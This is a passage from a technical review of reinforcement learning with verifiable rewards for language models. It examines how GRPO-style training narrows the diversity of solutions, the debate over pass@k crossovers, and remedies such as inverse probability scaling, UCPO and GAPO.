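| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

For small k, ReCo and GRPO were comparable. Late in training, 95% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to a question had distinct first 300 characters under ReCo, compared with 66% under GRPO, although this measures variety in wording rather than method.

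Park and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the smallest model. The response weight alone scored 68.1 and the token ratio alone 67.7, against 65.8 for GRPO. Because these tests change the update directly, they are stronger evidence than a correlation with entropy. But the response weight also shrinks the reward part of the update, to about 0.14 of its size with groups of eight and an average token probability of 0.9. The optimiser can largely compensate for a smaller overall step, but the KL penalty keeps its full size, so it becomes about seven times as strong relative to the reward. Some of ReCo's benefit may therefore come from staying closer to the base model. A GRPO run with a stronger KL penalty would have tested this.

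### When a penalty hits the right answers

The feedback discussed so far makes common correct responses more likely. Penalties on wrong responses can also make correct ones less likely, or cancel the increase in probability that their own reward should have produced.

The group of eight from the arithmetic puzzle shows this if the model chooses tokens one at a time. In this example, the three method a answers begin with "3", and the model writes method b as 9 × 6 ÷ 3. Three of the four wrong answers are 9 × 3 − 6, and the fourth begins with "3". The opening "9" appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, so its advantages add up to −2. With a step size of 0.1 and separate logits after each opening, the probability of "9" falls from 0.50 to 0.40. After "9 ×", the probability of the correct "6" rises from 0.25 to 0.31. The two changes cancel, so the probability of method b stays at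 0.125, although its answer had an advantage of +1. With one logit per response, method b would have risen to 0.141.

This update increases expected reward. Answers that begin with "9" usually fail, so making them less likely raises the total success rate from 0.50 to 0.60. Training can therefore favor one method over another even when both earn the same reward for success, because it lowers the probability of the first tokens of the method that fails more often along the way.

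In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of effect in language models. They named it lazy likelihood displacement, meaning that the log-probability of a correct response falls, or hardly rises, after training. For each question separately, they restored the original weights, made a single GRPO update from eight responses and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct ones. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero.

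For many questions, the correct responses became only slightly more likely under GRPO, and with DeepSeek-1.5B a large share of them became less likely. Without the penalties, the increase was often several times as large, though for some questions it was smaller. Only the penalties differed between the two updates, so this comparison isolates their effect better than most of the experiments on interference do.

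The gains were smallest where wrong responses were nearly right or had the correct answer in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues explain this with the two factors in the last-layer formula. They argue that a penalty does the most harm when the contexts have similar hidden vectors and the model makes similar prediction errors on the tokens. Their analysis lets the hidden vectors vary freely, so it leaves out the rest of the network.

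The experiment measures the correct responses together, so it doesn't show whether a common method or a rare one suffers more. Removing every penalty lowered Qwen-Math-1.5B's average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues instead weaken the penalty only on the tokens in wrong responses that do the most to keep correct responses from becoming more likely, and report consistent gains on maths benchmarks for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

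## How concentrated trained models are, and what it costs

To measure how narrow a real model becomes, researchers need questions with several known solutions and a program that can tell the solutions apart. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark of such questions, ModeBench, with five kinds of task:

| Task | What the model has to give | Two answers are the same solution if they have | Known solutions per question |
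| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a network, so that no linked points match | the same colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | An arithmetic expression that reaches a target | the same calculation, apart from order | 4.5 |
| Python | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | the same four divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Operations from a menu that solve an equation for x | the same intermediate equations | 5 |
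| PantryPlan | Ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits | the same ingredients | 18.2 |

The last column gives averages for the easiest of five levels. Each level has 384 training questions and 128 test questions per task. The model has to give only its answer, without written reasoning (six binary digits in PantryPlan). This makes solutions easy to identify, but it also makes the trained models rather different from models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

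### Three small models before and after training

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B on the easiest level, with groups of 16 and five random seeds per setting. They then drew 32 responses to every test question and computed pairwise diversity, the probability that two correct responses are different solutions.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL on each of the five tasks reduced its diversity in 14 of 15 cases. In Python, the model initially found more than one solution to 73 of the 128 test questions, but after training with Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22. Averaged over tasks, GRPO and Dr. GRPO reduced pairwise diversity by about 99% in the smallest model and by 51% to 65% in the two larger ones. To check that this wasn't sampling noise, the researchers drew 64 new responses per question for graph colouring and PantryPlan, and found that diversity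 had fallen in all 30 Dr. GRPO runs.

Training never used these test questions, so whatever narrowed the answers to them must have come through shared weights.

At the start of training, the smallest model's eight Python responses to a question were almost always all different. By the end, all eight were the same string on every question, whether it was right or wrong. In a separate search over training settings, the final model solved 22 of 128 questions (about 17.2%) in all 16 runs, so the runs had probably all settled on the same program and used it for every question. With independent logits, training makes wrong responses more equally likely, but here one wrong response took over, presumably because the same program had earned rewards on other questions.

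A completely concentrated model can score perfectly or very poorly. One of the five main runs solved every question, which a single program can do by trying 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn. This finds a divisor of any composite number up to 96, the largest number allowed at this level.

### Longer training and larger groups

One possible objection is that these runs were too short, or the groups too small, to find and keep several solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested both by giving Qwen2.5-0.5B 50% more samples, either as extra training or as larger groups. The averages over the five tasks were:

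| Dr. GRPO training | pass@8 | Pairwise diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of 16, eight passes | 0.444 | 0.004 |
| Groups of 16, twelve passes | 0.434 | 0.013 |
| Groups of 24, eight passes | 0.435 | 0.008 |

A diversity of 0.013 is still equivalent to about 1.01 equally common solutions. The result for larger groups matches the independent-logit model's prediction. Groups of several hundred might do better, but this experiment doesn't test them.

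Sampling from the trained models at temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely) never gave a diversity above 0.021 in the four tasks where diversity could be measured. A learning rate a quarter as large helped slightly, giving higher accuracy on graph colouring and PantryPlan, with diversities of 0.062 and 0.077.

### Leading models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the first three levels. These models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly once the researchers had corrected for formatting, but their average pairwise diversity was only 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.570, though it answered only 27.3% of its questions. On the task and level combinations that the researchers could measure for all seven, the leading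 models ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is equivalent to between 1.17 and 1.47 equally common solutions.

On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct. Two responses to the same question were identical 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had used all valid colourings equally often.

Asking many more times turned up few additional solutions. With 512 responses per question, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.7 to 2.6 colourings, depending on the level. In Python it found 1.3 to 3.8 solutions out of several hundred. On the second level of MathIR it found one, although at least five exist. A solution that made up 0.5% of correct responses would appear at least once in 512 of them 92% of the time, so most of the missing solutions probably have even smaller shares. Responses were more varied on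 PantryPlan, where the model found 5 to 7 of about 16 solutions, and the last 256 responses still added more than half a solution on average.

These results do not show that reward-based updates narrowed the leading models. Their developers have not published full details of the training, and outsiders cannot compare each model just before and just after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on similar worked answers could also have narrowed them, as could pretraining text that favours one way of solving a problem.

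Prompt and reasoning settings also affect diversity. Removing hints from the MathIR instructions added about 0.9 distinct solutions per eight correct responses from GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching off explicit reasoning raised pairwise diversity from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 but lowered it from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison also favours the small model. Pairwise diversity covers only questions with at least two correct responses, and a model that partly guesses among valid colourings will look diverse. Its variety may reflect uncertainty more than a range of methods.

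### The dispute over pass@k

Most evidence on larger training runs comes from mathematics benchmarks, where the program checks only the final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* began the dispute in 2025. It found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models when each had a single attempt at a problem, but the base models did better when both had many attempts. The range of problems the trained models could solve often shrank as training went on, and the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. Six training algorithms gave similar results, while distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, added new reasoning patterns. The paper concluded that current RLVR methods change how often a model uses abilities the base model already has.

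The ProRL paper, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replied that earlier runs had stopped too soon and that longer training expands what a model can solve.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questions whether the curves really cross. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses, so separate error bars at each k can't show that a model leads at one k and trails at another. Yang's test compares both models on the same problems and draws a confidence band around the whole curve of the difference in their pass@k. A crossover counts only if the band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

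Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of tests. The 2025 paper had used four of these nine models as evidence.

The token limit can change the result. A response that is cut off before it reaches an answer counts as wrong, and base models tend to write longer responses. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's responses and 12% of those from DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. DeepScaleR showed no crossover at this limit, an apparent crossover without statistical support at 16,000 tokens, and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

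Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, set the limit at 32,000 tokens and drew 128 responses per problem from each model:

| Trained model | pass@1, base → trained | Difference in pass@128 | Supported crossover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.60 → 0.68 | −0.020 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.60 → 0.72 | −0.021 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 0.74 → 0.80 | +0.008 | No |
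| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.74 → 0.78 | −0.001 | No |

These results don't fully support either side. The two larger models show that a crossover isn't inevitable, at least up to 128 attempts. But ProRL, the main example of expansion through long training, also fell behind its base model. DeepScaleR started from the same base model and lost about as much, so ProRL's longer training did not prevent the loss, though their training also differed in other ways.

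Yang also trained four models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and sampled up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. This is the best evidence that the loss can be real and lasting, although it comes from a single small base model.

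### Which problems the trained models lose

Yang found that training can make one problem easier and another harder even when both were equally hard at the start. ProRL's base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the two problems, average accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.41, while pass@128 fell from nearly 1 to 0.5.

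On average, training made hard problems easier. When the base model solved a problem only once in 128 or 256 attempts, the trained model typically succeeded 2 to 7 times as often. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but the trained model no longer could. On these, more than 99% of the trained model's responses finished normally but kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the trained model failed to solve most of these problems.

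The optimum under a KL penalty cannot explain such losses, because it raises the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem. Yang's explanation adds sharpening, which raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 and so favours common answers. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.1 and the power is 2. If a single wrong answer has the other 0.9, the odds of being right fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 81, before any gain from the reward. If 90 wrong answers share the 0.9 equally, the odds rise to slightly better than even. Sharpening can therefore reduce accuracy on a problem with one common wrong answer, even if the reward alone would have improved it. However, the reward alone does not imply sharpening, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why training causes it.

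This also limits how well pass@k can measure solution diversity. Over a benchmark, it depends only on the model's success rate P on each problem. In Yang's cases, the models concentrated on wrong answers, and pass@k doesn't show how many different methods they used on the problems they still solved.

d'Aliberti and colleagues have results on both measures. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, pass@32 fell from 0.875 to 0.767 after Dr. GRPO but only to 0.850 after MaxRL (with a single MaxRL run). Yet MaxRL also narrowed the correct solutions on ModeBench. Good coverage of problems on one benchmark thus tells us little about the variety of correct solutions on another. The reverse also holds. On ModeBench, pass@8 can rise while pairwise diversity falls.

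### Shrinkage first, expansion later

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose two stages of training that could reconcile the two sides. In the first, the model mostly samples tokens that are already common, raising the probability of good ones and lowering that of bad ones, while a better but rare token hardly changes. The second stage begins once the common good token is close to a probability of 1 and has little left to gain. When the model occasionally samples the better token, that token now gets a positive advantage and gradually replaces the common one. The model's capability boundary would therefore appear to shrink if training stopped in the first stage and to expand if it continued into the second.

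They derive this from the average change in a token's logit, which is proportional to

π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

where v is the token, A is the advantage and the sum runs over all other tokens u. When the advantages average to zero under the policy, the bracket is just A(v), and the formula becomes the ordinary gradient law. The two stages are therefore the same detour as in the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, where the second-best response led for a long time before the best one overtook it.

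The second stage happens only if the rare option is better. A token can be better by leading to a right answer more often than the alternatives, so long training may well improve accuracy in the way Yao and colleagues describe. But two solutions that are both always correct earn the same reward, so the rarer one never catches up. The account therefore gives no reason to expect lost variety among correct solutions to return.

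It also has trouble explaining the first stage. With exact gradients and independent logits, neither P nor pass@k ever falls on any problem. Leaving a rare token's probability unchanged forgoes a gain but doesn't lower pass@k, so the falls in pass@k must come from shared weights or sampling noise, which the formula leaves out. The longer runs on ModeBench showed no second stage in the diversity of solutions, but 50% more training is a weak test of a claim about prolonged training.

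### Whether every gain has a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, goes further and claims that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. The argument is a theorem about an idealised policy, and the paper reports no experiments on trained models.

In Liu's model, the policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies, such as writing code or reasoning in words, and uses the same mixture on every problem. If w_j is the probability of strategy j and s_xj is the probability that it solves problem x, the success rate on that problem is

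P_x = Σ w_j s_xj

Training multiplies each w_j by exp(f_j t), where f_j is strategy j's average success over all problems, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the replicator equation with strategies in place of responses.

The first premise, exclusive specialisation, is that every strategy has some problems that only it can solve. Since the strategies' probabilities sum to 1, making one more likely makes at least one other less likely, which lowers success on the problems that only the other strategy can solve. The second premise is that the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. Training then makes the hardest problems even harder, and because these problems dominate pass@k at large k, the base model eventually overtakes the trained model as k increases.

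Suppose code solves 70% of problems, words solve the other 30%, and each always fails on the other's problems:

| Probability of using code | pass@1 | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.995 → 0.871 |
| 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.988 → 0.996 |

The first row satisfies both premises and shows the predicted loss. In the second row, which satisfies only the first premise, success on the problems that need words falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but average pass@k rises for every k. The claim in the title therefore depends on both premises. Liu's statement that removing the crossover eliminates the entire gain in pass@1 is also too strong if only exclusive specialisation holds. Forbidding a loss on any single problem does eliminate the entire gain, but this is a stricter requirement than keeping average pass@k from falling.

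Liu acknowledges that the second premise is needed to force a crossover, and simulates what happens without it. Liu reports no crossovers in 400 such cases in the main text, but reports them in 15% in the appendix. The appendix also assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every problem, which contradicts exclusive specialisation. Weakening exclusive specialisation to give the other strategies only a small chance avoids the contradiction and still rules out a gain without any loss.

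The exact condition for this is that one can give every problem a positive weight so that all strategies have equal weighted success. It fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others everywhere. It can also fail when each strategy is the best at something. Liu's example has two specialists and a near-generalist:

| | First specialist | Second specialist | Near-generalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
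| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Moving probability from the specialists to the near-generalist in the ratio 6 to 4 leaves problem 1 unchanged and improves the other two.

The more serious limits come from the setting, which uses a single mixture of strategies for every problem. A real model reads the problem before it chooses a strategy, so it can learn to write code where code works and to use words elsewhere. Liu proves that if every problem had its own independent policy, training with exact gradients would never lower any success rate. Real networks are somewhere between these two cases. The setting also fixes each strategy's success rate, so the policy can't learn to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. Much of Liu's conclusion that reinforcement cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve is therefore built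 into the assumptions.

The theorem still helps explain how narrowing on one problem can cause failure on another. It fits well with the results for the Qwen2.5-Math models that stopped writing code during training and then did worse on science questions where code had been more accurate.

Published curves neither confirm nor refute the theorem. Liu cites a GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B on the benchmark Omni-MATH, where the trained model's advantage fell from 0.149 at one attempt to −0.008 at 256. By Yang's standard, this is not evidence of a crossover, because the final difference is so small and the curve has only five points and no confidence band. Yang's two 7-billion-parameter models don't disprove the theorem either, because they may do worse than their base models on individual problems or beyond 128 attempts.

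### What concentration costs

Repeated sampling helps when a program or a person can pick the right answer out of many, but only if the attempts don't all fail together. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, 100 attempts are no more useful than one. Mixing models helps because different models concentrate on different answers. For all 21 pairs of leading models, four responses from each contained 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct solutions than eight from one model did on average.

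Concentrated models also do worse when the task changes after they have answered. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew four correct answers to each question, then withdrew an option, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of the four still worked. They compared models trained with Dr. GRPO with more diverse ones that were also trained repeatedly on one stored example of each solution found. The diverse models more often had an answer that still worked, by 20 percentage points on graph colouring and by 8 to 10 on Countdown, Python and PantryPlan. On MathIR the difference was only 0.1 points, but there the stored examples had hardly increased diversity. Using only correct answers removes the effect of accuracy, so diversity is the most likely explanation, though the extra training may have changed the models in other ways.

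Third, concentration hinders training itself, because groups of responses that are all right or all wrong produce no update. In the Dr. GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B, only about 16% of groups produced an update, and in Python only 1.5%. The model had largely stopped learning even though, on more than half of the test questions, none of eight responses was right.

In a single run of Qwen2.5-7B on MathIR with MaxRL, pass@8 rose from 0.23 to 0.37 and then fell to zero. At the end, none of 4,096 responses was correct.

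### When one good answer is enough

Someone who needs only one expression that equals 18 loses nothing if the model always gives the same one. D'Aliberti and colleagues point out that more solutions are not better in themselves, since an alternative that passes the check may still be riskier or more expensive. Giving the same answer each time can be an advantage for a program that other software depends on.

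In Yang's results on the competition problems, ProRL scored about 11 percentage points higher than its base model with one attempt per problem and 2 points lower with 128. Both trained 1.5-billion-parameter models were reliably ahead with up to 10 attempts. The loss matters only to someone who can make many more attempts than that and can recognise a right answer among them.

The practice with stored examples raised pass@32 on AMC23 from 0.767 to 0.850, but accuracy hardly changed when the model always took its most likely token. Accuracy under majority voting rose much less than pass@32 did. A user who gets a single answer by either method would have noticed little difference.

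Pushing a trained model to give more varied responses can also lower its accuracy. With explicit reasoning off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of distinct correct solutions in eight responses from 0.67 to 1.15, but reduced the share of correct responses from 62% to 56%. When Kimi K3's temperature was raised from 1 to 1.5, most of its responses hit the token limit, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 21%.

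The argument that concentration is harmless is strongest when the model has settled on a correct answer and the task won't change. In the Python runs and on Yang's lost problems, the model was just as consistent but wrong.

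## Remedies that change the reward or the objective

In the group of eight, method a got three times the push of method b because it had three copies. One remedy reduces the reward for each copy when there are many. Another replaces the expected reward with an objective that specifies how probability should be divided among correct answers. Several other published remedies mainly change how much weight each prompt gets.

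### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, divides a response's reward by the probability of its outcome. A common outcome still appears more often, but it earns less each time, and the two effects cancel. With one logit per outcome, the logit of outcome i moves at the rate

r_i − π_i R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. The logit stops moving when π_i = r_i/R, so at the fixed point each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely. In the earlier example with three correct responses at 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, the log ratio of the leader to the second response falls at a rate of 0.06 at the start, whereas ordinary training raises it at 0.014.

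Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy reaches this point wherever it starts, because the rate above is the gradient of Σ r_i log π_i, which has a single peak. Maximising that sum amounts to supervised training on answers drawn in proportion to their rewards. The method therefore replaces the expected reward with an objective that sets the shares.

A program doesn't know the outcome probabilities, so their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates them from the group:

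1. Sample G responses and identify the outcome of each.
2. Compute each outcome's frequency in the group.
3. Divide each response's reward by the frequency of its outcome, or by a small floor ε if the frequency is lower than that.
4. Make an ordinary GRPO update with the scaled rewards.

In the group of eight, method a has frequency 3/8 and method b 1/8. Without a floor, each a response receives a reward of 8/3, the b response receives 8 and the wrong responses receive 0. The mean reward is 2, so before division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.67 for each a response, 6 for the b response and −2 for each wrong response. The three a advantages sum to 2, compared with 6 for b. With the division and a step size of 0.1, method a falls from 3 times as likely as b to 2.57 times, instead of rising to 3.66 times.

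In general, if both methods appear in the group, the log ratio of a to b changes by

−η D (N_a − N_b)

before the division, where D is the number of distinct correct solutions in the group. The sign is the opposite of the one under GRPO, so the method with fewer copies gains. This also happens when every response is correct. A group with seven a's and one b produces no update under GRPO, but here the scaled rewards are 8/7 and 8, and b gains. Training can therefore restore a minority solution on a problem that the model has already solved.

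The correction can't help a solution missing from the group. If method a is the only correct method present, it gains as usual. When method a has a probability of 50% and most other responses are wrong, method b needs a probability of about 7% to gain on average in groups of eight, and about 3% in groups of 16. As the wrong responses disappear, this threshold falls to zero for any group of three or more.

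### Recognising equal outcomes

The program needs a rule for which responses count as the same outcome, and a poor rule can disable the correction completely. Long responses are almost never identical, so if every different string counts as a separate outcome, every frequency is 1/G. Every reward then grows by the same factor, which GRPO's division cancels.

If the program compares only final answers, a maths problem has a single correct outcome. Each correct response then gets a reward of 1/m, where m is the fraction of the group that is correct. Subtracting the mean from these rewards gives MaxRL's advantages. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the factor of 1/m cancels and the result is plain GRPO.

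Sinha and colleagues' grid with two equally rewarded squares illustrates the same point. With IPS-GRPO instead of GRPO, the policy visited both squares about equally often, but it still settled on a few paths to each. The scaling preserved variety only among the outcomes that the program counted.

### Tests on grids, hypotheses and molecules

On a larger grid with several high-reward regions, the target was to visit each square in proportion to its reward. In two dimensions, the distance from the target distribution was 0.028 for GRPO and 0.003 for IPS-GRPO. In four dimensions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. GRPO is not designed to match this target distribution, so its failure to do so is expected.

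The language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark whose questions have a finite list of valid answers. The model proposes causal graphs that fit some observations, three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above, or logical formulas that fit partial data. A program reduces each answer to a standard form, so it can recognise equal ones. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B with a reward of 1 for any valid answer and measured the percentage of valid answers that the model found in repeated sampling, averaged over five seeds:

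| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but the tasks suit the method well. Like the expected number of distinct solutions, this measure depends on both accuracy and variety, so it doesn't show how the success rate changed.

The researchers also varied the group size and the floor on the causal task:

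| Group size | Floor 0.01 | Floor 0.1 | Floor 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 42.0 |
| 16 | 41.0 | 33.1 | 43.9 |
| 32 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 25.6 |
| 64 | 36.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 |

The first row is constant because the lowest possible frequency in a group of four is 0.25, so no floor ever applies. Sinha and colleagues read the table as showing that larger groups estimate frequencies better but produce more extreme weights, and they recommend moderate groups with mild clipping. The results support this only loosely, since the best setting has the highest floor, and groups of 32 with the same floor gave one of the worst results. The headline result for causal graphs is also the highest of the 15.

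A high floor weakens the correction considerably. In the group of eight, a floor of 0.2 cuts b's reward from 8 to 5, and b's total advantage then exceeds a's by 0.25 instead of 4. Two solutions both below the floor earn the same reward per copy, so the more common one gains more, as under GRPO. Yet the high floor gave far better results for groups of eight, which suggests that stable updates mattered at least as much as full correction.

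Sinha and colleagues put IPS-GRPO into REINVENT, an established method for training a small model to write chemical structures. The reward combined predicted binding to a viral protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. With 10,000 evaluations, the number of different molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and the number above 0.85 rose from 418 to 1,580. On a harder version that allowed only certain reactions, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80, while REINVENT found about one.

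The last result is impressive, but the comparison changes both the scaling and the training algorithm, since REINVENT doesn't use GRPO. If nearly all the molecules in a batch are different, the scaling has almost no effect, and much of the gain could come from switching to GRPO. A run with GRPO and no scaling would have shown how much each change contributed.

### A penalty for uneven shares

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, states the desired shares directly. For each prompt, its objective is

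log P − τ KL(u‖q)

where u gives every correct response an equal share and τ sets the strength of the penalty. (In UCPO, τ is not the entropy coefficient of the earlier section.) The first term rewards correctness. The second is zero when the shares are equal and grows without limit as any correct response disappears. For two methods with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.14, and for 0.999 and 0.001 it is 2.8. The unique maximum is a policy that is always right and divides its probability evenly.

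The direction of the divergence affects how training reaches its target. Minimizing the reverse form, KL(q‖u), amounts to rewarding the entropy of the shares. Its gradient weights each response by its current share, so a rare response contributes very little. The gradient of KL(u‖q) includes an equal push for every correct response, however rare.

Lochab and colleagues argue that an even division is optimal because it is the most robust. Suppose a change in the task disables one of four correct answers. A policy with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 keeps only 0.3 of its probability in the worst case, while an even policy keeps 0.75. The theorem is right, but it assumes that the change always hits the most common answer. If each answer is equally likely to fail, both policies keep 0.75 on average. For a single response, then, robustness favours equal shares only if someone cares about the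 worst case. (With several responses, variety helps on average too, as in d'Aliberti and colleagues' test with withdrawn options.)

With independent logits, the exact gradient of the objective changes the log ratio of two correct responses at the rate

(1 − τ − P)(q_a − q_b)

The leader therefore keeps gaining until the error rate falls below τ, as it does under a weak entropy bonus. But the penalty covers only correct responses, so τ can be much larger without encouraging wrong ones. Lochab and colleagues used τ = 0.2 in their language-model runs, so equalising would begin at a success rate of 80%.

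### From the objective to the update

The algorithm follows this gradient only approximately. It redistributes the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct responses in a group. It divides a fraction 1 − τ equally among all copies and the rest in inverse proportion to their probabilities.

In the group of eight with τ = 0.2, the advantage of each a falls from 1 to 0.93 and b's rises from 1 to 1.2. The three a's together still get 2.8, so the log ratio of a to b rises by 1.6η instead of 2η. On average over large groups, the inverse weights give both methods equal totals, but the other 80% of the update favours the common method as before. With independent logits, the published update therefore multiplies the speed of the feedback by 1 − τ but doesn't reverse it.

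Lochab and colleagues call the redistributed advantages equivalent to the objective's gradient, but they combine them with GRPO's penalties on wrong responses, which cancel the objective's push toward more equal shares. The difference is clearest when all eight responses are right, because the objective still favors more equal shares but GRPO's total advantage is zero, so there is nothing to redistribute.

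In their simulation with 20 outputs, UCPO kept the shares of the three correct ones close to equal, especially for larger τ. The total probability of a correct output stayed near 1, whereas a general entropy bonus increased variety by making wrong outputs more likely. The calculation above also predicts more equal shares as τ grows, but for small τ it predicts less equal shares than the simulation produced.

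Two long responses from a language model can easily differ in probability by a factor of many thousands, so the inverse weights give almost all of the redistributed advantage to the least likely correct response. With four correct responses and τ = 0.2, its advantage grows by 60% and the advantages of the other three shrink by 20%. In practice, UCPO therefore works much like a bonus for the most unusual correct response in each group, whether it is unusual in method, wording or length.

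Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64 as percentages, averaged over five maths benchmarks, for UCPO and some of the methods they compared it with. The last column gives the average fraction of a correct solution's equations that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem.

| Method | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | New equations |
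| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 | 0.182 |
| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 | 0.181 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 0.187 |
| F-GRPO | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 | 0.184 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 | 0.215 |

UCPO has the highest pass@64 for all three models and the most varied equations. Its pass@1 is about the same as GRPO's for the two larger models and 2 points lower for the smallest. The variety in equations is more relevant here, because pass@64 depends only on success rates. But an 18% increase is still far from an even division, and different equations can belong to the same method. The distilled models could write at most 3,072 tokens, a limit low enough to affect pass@k comparisons, as Yang showed.

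### Bonuses for rare answers

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, start from a simpler task, in which the model has to pick an item from a list where all items are equally good. Their method, GAPO, gives a valid answer the reward

1 − (f − 1/L)

where f is the answer's frequency among the valid responses in the group and L is the number of items. An invalid answer gets −1.

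This subtracts from the reward where inverse scaling divides it, and the subtraction is weaker. With the two methods of the arithmetic puzzle as the list, each a in the group of eight earns 0.75 and b earns 1.25. After subtracting the mean, the three a's have a total advantage of 2.44 and b has 1.31, so a still pulls ahead. For these shares and large groups, b starts to gain only when more than 80% of responses are valid. Picking from a list easily meets that condition, but a hard maths problem doesn't. (The reward also depends on the rest of the group, so GRPO's baseline takes back part of the bonus, the distortion that Team-GRPO corrects.)

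Anschel and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on lists of 4 to 12 items and then asked them to choose from lists on new topics, such as planets and musical instruments. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfectly even choice, fell from 0.43 to 0.06 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 0.31 to 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

More surprisingly, variety also increased on questions without a list, such as "Name one city anywhere in the world". In 500 attempts per question, the larger model gave an average of 24 different answers before training and 147 afterwards. Training had never rewarded variety on open questions, so this gain must have spread through the shared weights, as narrowing does. Poems, jokes and short stories also became more varied.

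Accuracy on samples of about 200 benchmark questions changed little. On grade-school maths it fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict marking of the answer format but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under lenient marking. All these comparisons are with the model before training, so they don't separate the effect of the frequency term from that of the rest of the training.

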